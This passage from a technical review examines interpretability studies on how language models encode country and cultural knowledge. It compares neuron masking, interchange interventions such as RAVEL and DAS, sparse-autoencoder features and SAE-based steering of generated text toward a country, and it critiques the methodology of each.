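Masking the neurons that remain after the filter leaves accuracy on the reading test at 96% to 100% in all six models tested. Without the filter, accuracy falls from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.13% in Microsoft's phi-4, but stays above 98% in the other four. Yamamoto and colleagues take this to confirm that the filter removes name neurons. But if a model had lost only the name, guessing among the four options would still give about 25% accuracy. Scores near zero suggest that the two models stopped giving usable answers. The reading test has no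 version with the content removed, so the neurons that rank highest on it probably include some that a model needs to answer any question about a passage.

The masked models can still read the country's name, so their failures on cultural questions must have another cause. A masked model may have lost its facts about Iran, or only the ability to retrieve them from the name. The reading test cannot distinguish these cases, because copying "Iran" from a passage requires no facts about the country.

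### Masking in six models

Yamamoto and colleagues first looked for culture-general neurons, which support answers about all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD. They took the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons, then applied the name filter. In gemma-3-12b-it, this left 8,087 neurons, about 0.7% of the total. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen neurons and averaged the results over ten such choices. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing scores 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

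| Model | BLEnD: unchanged | BLEnD: culture neurons masked | BLEnD: random neurons masked | CommonsenseQA: unchanged | CommonsenseQA: culture neurons masked | CommonsenseQA: random neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
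| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

The effect on BLEnD is large in every model and extends to topics that were not used to select the units. Accuracy on CulturalBench, another set of cultural questions, also fell, from 78.1% to 62.0% in gemma-3-12b-it. Masking had a less consistent effect on how well models predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey in a given country, lowering the score in four models and slightly raising it in phi-4 and Falcon3.

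How selective the masking is depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost almost as much on CommonsenseQA as on BLEnD. Its score at judging whether a sentence answers a question also fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, where guessing scores 50%. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that CommonsenseQA contains some cultural questions, such as which island country ferrets are popular in. This may explain small losses, but it hardly explains Llama's 25-point loss on CommonsenseQA, especially since the larger gemma-3-27b-it lost less than two points. In Llama, the "culture" neurons seem to contribute a good deal to general tasks.

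Random neurons are also a lenient comparison, since most neurons barely affect any answer. A stricter comparison would be to mask neurons that the same pipeline had selected on an unrelated subject, such as chemistry. If the BLEnD score then fell by 20 points, most of the effect would come from masking influential neurons, not cultural ones.

The selection also depends heavily on the benchmark. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search in gemma-3-12b-it with NormAd, which asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable in a given country. This search selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 were also among the 8,087 selected with BLEnD. The overlap is far larger than the 57 or so neurons expected by chance, but most neurons in each set are not in the other. Ablating the BLEnD neurons that the NormAd search had missed still lowered accuracy on NormAd from 55.4% to 51.1%. Neither search therefore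 finds all the neurons that contribute to cultural answers.

### Written answers suffer less than multiple-choice ones

BLEnD also has short-answer questions, which the model answers in its own words. These are the study's closest test of generated text. Yamamoto and colleagues asked them in the main language of each country or region, using 13 languages, and allowed up to 512 tokens per response. They counted a response as correct if it contained any of the answers local people had given.

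The table compares the losses from masking the same neurons as before. Guessing gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so the last column shows how much of the accuracy above 25% the masking removed.

| Model | Short answers: unchanged | Short answers: culture neurons masked | Short answers: random neurons masked | Share of short-answer accuracy lost | Share of multiple-choice accuracy above chance lost |
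|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 51.1 | 42.8 | 49.1 | 16% | 67% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 57.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 19% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.7 | 36.0 | 46.3 | 25% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 20.6 | 39.4 | 53% | 80% |
| phi-4 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 25% | 74% |
| Falcon3-10B | 28.4 | 23.4 | 26.9 | 17% | 68% |

Masking the neurons removed two thirds of gemma-3-12b-it's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions, but only a sixth of its correct short answers. If the neurons had been the model's only store of these facts, both should have collapsed. The neurons may be especially important for answering English multiple-choice questions, the task used to select them. The model may also retrieve some facts without them when the question is in Korean or Persian. And the scoring favors long responses, since a model that lists ten snacks is likely to include a correct one. Testing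 short answers in English would help to separate these explanations.

Even without ablation, a model can do much better on multiple-choice questions than when it has to write the answer. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models on figures from ten mythologies, such as the Finnish or Egyptian sun god. When a model read a figure's name and role, a linear classifier correctly identified the mythology from the model's internal state 79% of the time. The models picked the right figure from ten options 67% of the time, but wrote the right name only 26% of the time. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures but fail to express them. The classifier and the multiple-choice task both supply the name, so a simpler explanation is that recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Under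 either explanation, a model's multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what it will write.

Even the short answers say little about where a model would set a story, because each question names its country.

### Neurons for a single country

To find neurons for one country, Yamamoto and colleagues computed the scores on that country's questions alone, kept the top 0.3% and applied the name filter. They then dropped neurons that contribute about equally to many countries. A neuron stays in the set for Mexico, for example, only if its score for Mexico is at least half a standard deviation above its average across the 16 countries and regions. This requirement is mild, because a neuron whose scores followed a bell curve would meet it for about five of the 16. The sets for eight countries ranged from 2,101 to 3,041 neurons in gemma-3-12b-it and from 345 to 782 in Llama-3.1-8B.

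After each set was masked, the 16 countries and regions were ranked by how much accuracy fell, with 1 for the largest drop, and the ranks were averaged over the six models. The target country always had the average rank closest to 1. Its average was 1.00 for China and South Korea, 1.17 for Mexico and 3.50 for Iran, so in some models masking Iran's neurons lowered accuracy more on questions about other countries than on questions about Iran. On NormAd, there was no clear link between the masked country and the countries affected, which suggests that these neurons support knowledge of facts more than knowledge of etiquette.

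Masking a country's neurons often affects related countries the most after the country itself. When Yamamoto and colleagues masked Mexico's neurons, Spain was the second most affected, with an average rank of 3.83. Masking Indonesia's neurons mostly affected Indonesia and its province West Java. The researchers conclude that historically or geographically related cultures share neurons.

Some of this pattern arises because Spain and Indonesia seem to lose accuracy easily whichever neurons are masked. When Mexico's neurons were masked, Indonesia ranked right behind Spain, with an average rank of 4.00. When China's were masked, Spain ranked second, at 3.67. Under the other seven countries' neurons, Spain and Indonesia have average ranks of 5.8 and 5.9, where about 9 would be typical. Part of Spain's drop after masking Mexico's neurons is therefore the drop it usually shows when any country's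 neurons are masked.

Comparing whole groups is more reliable and gives mixed results. When the researchers masked British neurons, the other European countries had an average rank of 5.4, compared with 9.5 for countries elsewhere. When they masked Chinese neurons, the other Asian countries and regions averaged 8.8 and the rest 9.2, a very small difference. "Asia" is a very broad group here, since it includes both Azerbaijan and North Korea.

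Masking Indonesia's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered BLEnD accuracy for every country and region, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to suppress only one country. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that those neurons help with the benchmark task itself.

### Pieces of knowledge or a switch for the country

A neuron that supports answers about Iran could work in at least two ways. It might store particular facts, such as what people eat at the new year. Or it might signal to later layers that the text is about Iran, so that they retrieve whichever Iranian facts are relevant to the question. A neuron of the second kind would be far more useful for controlling where a story takes place.

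Yamamoto and colleagues reasoned that a neuron that signals which country is relevant should help on most questions about that country. They tested this in gemma-3-12b-it, using questions to which the model gave the right answer a probability above one half. The top Iran neuron had a positive score on only 38% of these questions about Iran, and it also scored highly on some about Azerbaijan. The top culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29% of all these questions, spread over many countries and topics. From this, they infer that these neurons encode pieces of cultural knowledge rather than a general signal about which culture is relevant.

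The inference is reasonable for the neurons examined, but CULNIG's name filter makes a switch hard to find. A neuron that signals "Iran" whenever a text concerns Iran would probably also help on the reading test, where the model has to carry the country's name forward, and CULNIG would then discard it. A switch could also consist of many neurons, each covering some of the questions.

The results across topics don't fully fit the idea that ablation removes knowledge of a country. If each neuron held a few facts about food, work or sport, masking it should have little effect on questions about family and holidays, but accuracy on those topics fell by 21 to 30 points. Presumably, some of the masked neurons do something that answering many cultural questions requires, such as connecting a country to its customs. Masking polysemantic neurons that hold unrelated facts about several topics would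 also cause this drop.

Other evidence suggests that part of the switching happens in attention. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models whom a festival should choose to speak on Feng Shui, a Chinese person or an equally experienced Caucasian American, with "either" as a third option. They also asked directly which identity is most associated with the practice. On a set of such items, Gemma-2-9B picked the associated identity in 89% of the direct questions but only 26% of the decisions. (Whether it should pick anyone in the decisions is a moral question that they leave open.)

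They then found two or three attention heads per model, in layers 7 to 16, that link an identity to the cultural item. Blocking this link reduced the association's influence on the model's decision by 9% to 23.5% across eight models, while blocking random heads had almost no effect. When the models generated their answers, the share of culturally associated choices fell by only 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points. Blocking the heads also weakened the models' answers to the direct questions, in most cases by at least as large a percentage. The heads therefore seem to help the models both recall the association and act on it.

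### Why CAPE finds different neurons

Namazifard and Galke used CAPE, the entropy method from the previous section, and found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers. But Yamamoto and colleagues, using CULNIG, found them in the MLP blocks of early to middle layers in all six models. In gemma-3-12b-it, which has 48 layers, layers 12 to 14 had the most.

Yamamoto and colleagues tried to reproduce CAPE in gemma-3-12b-it using the published code. About half of the culture neurons remained after they subtracted the language neurons, close to the original average, but most of those were Chinese or English. Only 60 of 412 Danish neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained. Masking the full culture sets raised perplexity most on the matching culture's texts, as in the original study, but masking only the remaining neurons had little effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, Namazifard and Galke had found that the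 remaining neurons accounted for about three quarters of the full effect.

Yamamoto and colleagues also masked the CAPE neurons while the model answered cultural questions in English, and scores barely changed. They note that this would be expected if the neurons serve other languages. The experiment is also a fairly direct test of Namazifard and Galke's claim that the surviving neurons are largely independent of language.

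The replication is not decisive. Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model, while Namazifard and Galke used the version without instruction tuning. Settings such as input length may also have differed, and Yamamoto and colleagues did not rerun Llama-3.1-8B.

The two measures may explain part of the disagreement. Perplexity on Persian text depends on every word, while accuracy on English questions depends mostly on retrieving a fact. Yamamoto and colleagues cite evidence that models convert different languages into a shared form in early layers, process meaning in middle layers, and convert back in late layers. If so, neurons in the late layers could matter a lot for writing Persian but very little for recalling what Iranians eat. Consistent with this, Chelombitko and colleagues found that in all 18 of their models, the correct mythological name began to appear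 as the most likely next token only in the last 12% of the layers.

CAPE's averaging over tokens may explain even more of why it selects neurons in the upper layers. When Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the maximum with the mean in their own pipeline, the selected neurons moved to the very early and very late layers. The questions and gradients were the same, so the averaging alone caused the shift. CAPE's upper-layer neurons are therefore more likely to track language or style than to be a sign that cultural knowledge is concentrated in those layers.

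### Neurons for cultures in pictures

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) provide a partly independent check in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, which studies models that take images as well as text. They used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries. One question shows tilgul, an Indian sesame sweet, and asks on which occasion people usually eat it. The question doesn't name a country, so the model has to recognise the sweet. Zhao and colleagues used English translations of all the questions, grouped them into 25 cultures, and recorded activations on half of the questions, keeping only those that the model answered correctly.

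Their selection rule, Contrastive Activation Margin or ConAct, assigns each neuron to the culture for which it is active on the largest share of tokens. Its score is the gap to the runner-up:

$$s_n = P_n^{(1)} - P_n^{(2)}$$

A neuron active on 30% of tokens for Ireland and 28% for Norway scores 0.02. One active on 12% for Ireland and at most 3% for any other culture scores 0.09, so it ranks higher. For each culture, Zhao and colleagues zeroed 1% of the MLP neurons and tested the model on the other half of the questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of answers that changed.

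| Model | Accuracy: own culture | Accuracy: other cultures | Accuracy: random neurons | Answers changed: own culture | Answers changed: other cultures | Answers changed: random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 12.6% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 | 13.0% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7.0% |

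In Qwen and Pangea, the effect is specific to the target culture but small. Qwen gets about 60% of the questions right, so it still answers most of them correctly after the masking. In LLaVA, the effect hardly differs between cultures. The results for single cultures are noisy, because most have only 100 to 200 test questions. Ireland has 163, so a drop of 5.5 points there would be nine questions. When Zhao and colleagues split the Indian questions by language, masking the neurons for the Marathi group raised accuracy on that group's questions by 4 points.

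They also tried the entropy rule behind CAPE on the same all-English questions. In Qwen and Pangea, masking the neurons it selected changed accuracy by less than one point. In LLaVA, masking lowered accuracy by 4.4 points for both the target culture and the others. So with language held constant, the rule found no culture-specific neurons in any of the three models, which agrees with the failed replication.

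The selection rule also affected which layers the neurons came from. In LLaVA, one rule ranked neurons by how far their activity for one culture differed from their average, and it selected mostly from layers 15 to 24. ConAct selected relatively more from the first seven layers. Both rules used the same activations, so the layers where culture neurons are found may depend as much on the rule as on the model.

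## Can a model be made to place a city in another country without disturbing other facts?

Zeroing a country's neurons can only show that a model's answers get worse, which can happen for many reasons. Changing one fact to a specific new value is a more demanding test. If some units encode the country that a model assigns to Paris, setting them to the right values should make the model place Paris in Japan and still answer that people in Paris speak French.

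### Copying values from one run into another

The standard tool for this is the interchange intervention, which gives selected units the values they have on a different input. Suppose a program runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records the selected units' activations at the word "Tokyo". It then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replaces the same units' activations at "Paris" with the recorded ones. The later layers use the replaced activations. If the units encode the country, the answer changes from France to Japan.

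The program then makes the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the units encode more than the country.

This test has two advantages over zeroing. It sets each unit to a value that the unit takes for some city, although the mixture of Tokyo's and Paris's values may never occur naturally. It also checks for a specific new answer. A damaged model may stop answering "France", but it's unlikely to answer "Japan" by accident.

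Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around such interventions. Its questions about cities cover country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. For Llama-2-7B, they kept the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates on which the model did best, so that it answered 97.1% of the questions correctly before any intervention.

Let $M_{F \leftarrow s}(b)$ be the model's answer to a prompt about city $b$ when the units $F$ have the values they take for city $s$. For the country, the two scores are

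$$\mathrm{Cause} = P\big[M_{F \leftarrow s}(b_{\text{country}}) = \text{country of } s\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{A \neq \text{country}} P\big[M_{F \leftarrow s}(b_A) = \text{attribute } A \text{ of } b\big]$$

where $b_A$ is a prompt that asks for attribute $A$. Cause measures how often the country changes as intended, and Iso how often the other five attributes stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause near 0% and an Iso near 100%, so it scores about 50%. Scores in the low fifties are therefore no achievement.

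The test requires a model to place the same city in both Japan and Europe, which is impossible. A model that worked out the continent from the country would change both answers, and its Iso score would fall. A low Iso score can therefore mean either that the selected units mix several facts or that the model sensibly derives one fact from another.

### Neurons, SAE features and learned subspaces

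Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which part of the residual stream to copy at the last token of the city's name. The "neurons" in this comparison are single coordinates of the residual stream, whereas most searches for country units rank MLP neurons. Single coordinates are a fairly weak baseline because the residual stream has no preferred basis.

To select neurons, Huang and colleagues trained a mask that gives each coordinate a number between 0 (keep the value for Paris) and 1 (copy the value for Tokyo). Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives the intended answers, and pushes them towards 0 or 1. To select SAE features, they trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute and took the features with large weights.

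The third option is distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns directions instead of choosing among existing coordinates. It starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another, which form the rows of a matrix $W$, and copies only the part of the state that lies along them:

$$h' = h_b + W^\top W\,(h_s - h_b)$$

It then adjusts the directions to make the intended answer more probable, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

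A small example shows why editing directions can work where editing neurons fails. Suppose a state has two coordinates, and later layers read the country from their sum and the continent from their difference. Paris is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and Tokyo is (6, 0), with a sum and difference of 6. Moving Paris to Japan but keeping it in Europe requires a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which is (4, 2). Copying Tokyo's first coordinate gives (6, 1) and copying its second gives (3, 0), and both change the difference as well as the sum. Copying Tokyo's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes only the sum and gives (4, 2).

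The table shows the results for the country attribute in Llama-2-7B, in percent, on cities that the methods had not seen in training.

| What the intervention copies | Country changed (Cause) | Other attributes kept (Iso) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55 |
| Neurons, trained to change the country | 70.6 | 44.8 | 58 |
| Neurons, also trained to keep the rest | 73.0 | 58.6 | 66 |
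| DAS, trained to change the country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57 |
| DAS, also trained to keep the rest | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74 |

Ordinary DAS changes the country most often, but it also changes most of the other answers. Also training it to preserve those answers makes it much more selective, but it then changes the country in only about two thirds of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE, because its features came from a classifier rather than from training on interventions.

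All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues used had particular difficulty separating country from language. Continent and language were easier to separate. This could mean that the model stores country and language in overlapping directions, or that it derives a city's language partly from its country. The result also matters for the attempts to subtract language neurons from culture neurons, since the two kinds of information may overlap even when every prompt is in English.

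The results also depend on the layer. With the more selective version of DAS, interventions on the country began to work reasonably well at layer 8 of 32, but Iso was about 0.5 at that layer and 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of the city's name, although the model may spread the information over several tokens. *HyperDAS* (2025) addresses this by training a second network to find where to intervene, without exhaustively searching layers and tokens.

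### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a simpler version of this test with two attributes, country and continent. GPT-2 small answers correctly for few cities, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept 40 cities with single-token names. They trained masks for both neurons and the features of four published SAEs, which makes their comparison of the two fairer than the one in RAVEL.

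At layer 1, copying the selected neurons changed the country in 96% of cases but kept the continent in only 46%. DAS changed the country in 94% and kept the continent in 93%. The best SAE, from OpenAI, performed about as well as the neurons, at 95% and 51%, and the other three SAEs did worse than the neurons at every layer tested.

The neuron result is weaker than its average of 71% suggests. The mask for "country" copied 89% of the neurons, while the mask for "continent" copied 12%. Copying nearly all the neurons changes the country almost every time, but the continent stays correct mainly when both cities are on the same continent. Copying very few neurons rarely changes the continent, but it leaves the country alone. The masks may therefore have found hardly any neurons that separate the two facts.

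DAS clearly separated them, but Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities, not the cities themselves, into training and test sets. DAS could therefore have learned directions that work only for these 40 cities. Its lower scores on unseen cities in RAVEL are a reason to treat the 94% with caution, although the model and the number of attributes also differ.

SAEs are also at a disadvantage because they don't reproduce the model's state exactly. When Chaudhary and Geiger passed the state at layer 1 through one of the SAEs without copying anything, GPT-2 gave the right answer for only about half of the cities. With OpenAI's SAE, it was still right for about 95% of them.

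### Newer models and methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes the city task in a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, with country, continent and language as the attributes and Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as the models. Half of the prompts test the attribute the intervention should change, and half test another that should stay the same, so a single accuracy figure covers both requirements.

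Two later papers added results on the same task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two variants of DAS that add nonlinear functions during training. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) tests a randomly chosen subspace and a method that needs no correct answers. In that method, a researcher lists the possible answers, and the training targets come from the model's own probabilities for them. The table shows accuracy in percent at each method's best layer.

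| What the intervention copies | Gemma-2-2B: country | Llama-3.1-8B: country | Llama-3.1-8B: continent | Llama-3.1-8B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 51 | 51 | 62 | 57 |
| Whole state | 57 | 53 | 62 | 57 |
| SAE features | 56 | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Neurons | 65 | 59 | 80 | 64 |
| DAS | 67 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Muratore and Mathis's method | 60 | 63 | 77 | 67 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | not tested | 79 | 89 | 79 |
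| DAS with an added MLP | not tested | 78 | 89 | 79 |

The random subspace probably scores higher for continents than for countries because two cities often share a continent but seldom share a country. When they share a continent, the unchanged answer is correct. For countries, a random subspace does no better than an intervention with no effect.

Seen against that floor, 64% for DAS in Llama is modest. If DAS had left every other attribute intact, it would have changed the country in only 28% of cases:

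$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 28\% = 64\%$$

If the intervention succeeded equally often at changing the country and preserving the other attributes, it would have changed the country 64% of the time and disturbed the other attributes 36% of the time. The combined figure doesn't show the two success rates separately, and both matter to anyone who wants to use the intervention.

The increase from 64% to 79% shows that the lower score was due more to the method than to the model. Mueller and colleagues had warned that they did not tune their baselines exhaustively. But Arad and colleagues caution that a more flexible method may succeed by learning the country itself during training instead of finding where the model represents it. Running the same search on a model with random weights would be a useful check, as it would for searches that rank neurons.

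Muratore and Mathis's method did worse than ordinary DAS for all three attributes in both models. They attribute this to the model not clearly favoring any of the listed answers, which covered all three attributes at once. The most probable listed answer was correct for only 43.8% of prompts about continents.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. They used published SAEs that other groups had trained for general use. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 200 SAEs, and the best on the city test were Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained with nested sets of features of increasing size. Training SAEs to preserve the model's output, as two of Chaudhary and Geiger's were, seems to make them worse at this task. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that such SAEs scored notably lower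 on RAVEL than others that preserved the output about equally well.

Two more recent papers report similar Disentangle scores for SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a widely used SAE, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE trained on that layer. Both scores come from SAEBench's version of the test, so they aren't directly comparable with the 56% in the table.

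Chanin repeated the evaluation five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the Disentangle score but 0.019 for the Cause score. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by nearly as much as Cause rose. The same SAE can thus yield an intervention that changes the country more often or one that disturbs other facts less, depending on chance in training the mask. Researchers should report both scores, because the average doesn't show this difference.

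### A swap can succeed without all the country units

Copying Tokyo's values into some of the units that encode the country may change the answer to Japan, even if other units still encode France. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about SAE features and argue that zero ablation is a stronger test of whether a set of features is complete.

A good score on the city test therefore doesn't mean that zeroing the same units would stop the model from placing Paris in France. Suau and colleagues found the same asymmetry between forcing and zeroing expert units in GPT-2.

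A successful swap may not reveal the mechanism the model normally uses. Muratore and Mathis note that several different subspaces can pass the same test, and that a subspace can change the answer through a route unrelated to the variable it supposedly holds. Testing on unseen cities and new prompts makes such an accidental solution less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Swapping also needs a source to copy from, such as the sentence about Tokyo. Muratore and Mathis trained a controller to set the answer to multiple-choice questions without a source. It produced the requested answer 94.8% of the time when they trained it together with its subspace, but 81.7% when they attached it to a subspace DAS had already found. Evidently, the best subspace for copying an answer is not always the best for setting one without a source. They did not try the controller on cities.

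### From a one-word answer to a story

An intervention that reliably changed the country the model assigns to unseen cities, and nothing else, would be good evidence that the model has a separable country variable. Later layers would then be using one part of the state for the country and other parts for the continent and language. The results so far partly support this, since learned directions separate the attributes better than neurons do, but still imperfectly.

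Changing such a variable might have little effect on a long text. The prompts in these experiments name a city and ask for a single fact, and *MIB* scores only two generated tokens. In a story set in Paris, the Seine, the cafés and the characters' names may all come from associations with "Paris" that don't pass through the country variable. Each mention of Paris also creates a new internal state, so the program would have to repeat the intervention throughout the story.

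Selectivity may even be a disadvantage when the goal is to move a story from France to Japan. An intervention with a perfect RAVEL score would leave the inhabitants speaking French in a European time zone, and the story might remain French except when someone names the country. A less selective intervention that also changed the language and the continent could do more to move the story to Japan, although those extra changes would lower its RAVEL score.

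The test also cannot be applied to a prompt that names no place. When a model starts writing about a wedding and the text does not yet have a setting, there is no city token to copy Tokyo's values into.

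## Do sparse-autoencoder features control country content better than neurons?

Unlike swapping, steering works on a prompt that names no place, because it can add the same direction to the residual stream whatever the text is about. Khanuja and colleagues built directions for 22 countries and regions from sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features and added them while models wrote recipes, stories and poems. They compared the results with text from prompts that name the country, but not with steering by neurons, so comparing SAE features with neurons also requires evidence from other studies.

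### How an SAE rewrites a state

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the internal states of a language model, without changing the language model itself. Its encoder turns a state $h$ of $D$ numbers into $K$ feature activations, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation of the state. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), and with the usual linear decoder,

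$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$. The decoder therefore reconstructs the state as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. $K$ is much larger than $D$. For Gemma-2-9B's residual stream, $D$ is 3,584, and $K$ is about 16,000 in each layer for the smaller of the two SAE sizes that Khanuja and colleagues used.

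Training rewards a close approximation with few active features, for instance by minimising

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the cost of using features. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) lists two common alternatives to this penalty, which are to keep only the largest few activations or to cut off all those below a threshold.

The case for SAE features over neurons rests on superposition, the idea that a model has too few neurons to give each concept its own. An SAE has more features available, and its sparsity penalty favors representing a sentence about Galway with a few features that fit it well rather than dozens that each fit it a little. Early work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made this approach look promising.

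However, this objective trains SAE features only to describe the state, so a feature, like a neuron, can be a good detector without affecting what the model writes.

To test the effect of a feature, one can change it and leave the rest of the state alone:

$$h' = h + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $v = 0$ ablates the feature, and setting $v$ to a high value forces it on. Both edits keep the part of $h$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which avoids the damage that replacing $h$ with $\hat h$ can cause.

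### From 4,334 statements to country prototypes

Khanuja and colleagues started with CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures mined from the web. They sampled 100 statements for each country and had GPT-4.1 write about 100 more, instructing it to avoid naming countries, cities and famous landmarks. After a factual check by another model, they had 4,334 statements.

Khanuja and colleagues added the generated statements because every CANDLE statement contains its country's name. When they used CANDLE alone with Gemma-2-2B, 14.1% of the selected features came from the first layer, where a state reflects little more than the current word. With the extra statements, the share fell to 0.17%. CANDLE alone yielded 4,473 features and the full dataset apparently yielded 11,961, but only 888 features were in both sets. They report that the highest-ranked features were largely the same, but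 the rest of the selection depends on which sentences are used, as it does for neurons.

For each statement, they recorded every feature's highest activation over the tokens, the same summary that Suau and colleagues used for neurons. They then scored each feature by the mutual information between its activation $A_j$ and the country label $C$:

$$I(A_j; C) = \sum_{a,c} P(a,c)\,\log\frac{P(a,c)}{P(a)\,P(c)}$$

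Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the country. The selected features are the highest-ranked ones that together account for 10% of the total mutual information. This method gives one set of features for all 22 countries, whereas average precision would give a separate ranking for each. It can also select features whose activations are unusually low for some countries, while average precision would favor only high activations.

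A toy example from the paper shows what the selection discards. Suppose there are three statements about each of three countries, and an SAE has four features. The table shows how many of each country's statements activate each feature, and the mutual information calculated from whether the feature is active.

| Feature | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
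| Rice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Baseball | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Tea | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Breakfast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

People eat breakfast everywhere, so an active breakfast feature doesn't help identify the country and is excluded. A tea feature is kept, although it isn't enough to distinguish Japan from the United Kingdom with certainty.

Khanuja and colleagues call the remaining activations a cultural embedding. A country's prototype is the average of these embeddings over the country's statements. The activations in their example give prototypes of (4.67, 0, 1.67) for Japan, (0, 4.33, 0) for the United States and (0, 0, 5.00) for the United Kingdom, where the three values are for rice, baseball and tea.

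### Turning a prototype into a steering vector

The steering vector starts from the difference between the target's prototype and the average prototype of all the other countries. For the United Kingdom, this is

$$\delta = (0,\ 0,\ 5.00) - (2.33,\ 2.17,\ 0.83) = (-2.33,\ -2.17,\ 4.17)$$

Steering towards the United Kingdom therefore adds tea and subtracts rice and baseball. For Japan, the difference is (4.67, −2.17, −0.83), so steering towards Japan slightly suppresses tea, because the British statements mention it more. Such a vector exaggerates what sets a country apart and can suppress things typical of that country but more typical of another.

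The decoder converts the difference into a direction in the residual stream, $v = W_d\,\delta$, and the program adds this direction with strength $\alpha$.

Unlike an ablation, the intervention adds the same vector whatever the text is about, so a negative entry for rice lowers the state along the rice feature's direction even if that feature is already at zero. It also combines thousands of features and, in the main configuration, acts at every layer of Gemma-2-9B. If the steered text becomes more Thai, the result doesn't show which features were responsible or whether the model normally needs any of them.

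### Steered text against a prompt that names the country

The tests used 24 creative prompts, including "Write me a recipe for a local dish" and a request to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old. Khanuja and colleagues compared the steered model's text with text from the unsteered model when the prompt included "I am from Thailand", or the equivalent for another country. Two language models judged each pair, and a text won only if both chose it.

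In Gemma-2-9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the target culture and lost 24%. On rarity, meaning how little known the cultural material is, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering and naming the country together beat naming it alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. Smaller models gained less, with Gemma-2-2B winning 37% and losing 29% on rarity.

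These are some of the clearest results on shifting free text towards a country, but the comparison favours steering in several ways. The prompt "I am from Thailand" describes the user and doesn't ask for Thai content. A model that responds by explaining photosynthesis without mentioning Thailand has answered sensibly, but it ranks below one that sets the explanation in a rice field. A prompt such as "Set this in Thailand and use details that locals would recognise" would be a fairer baseline.

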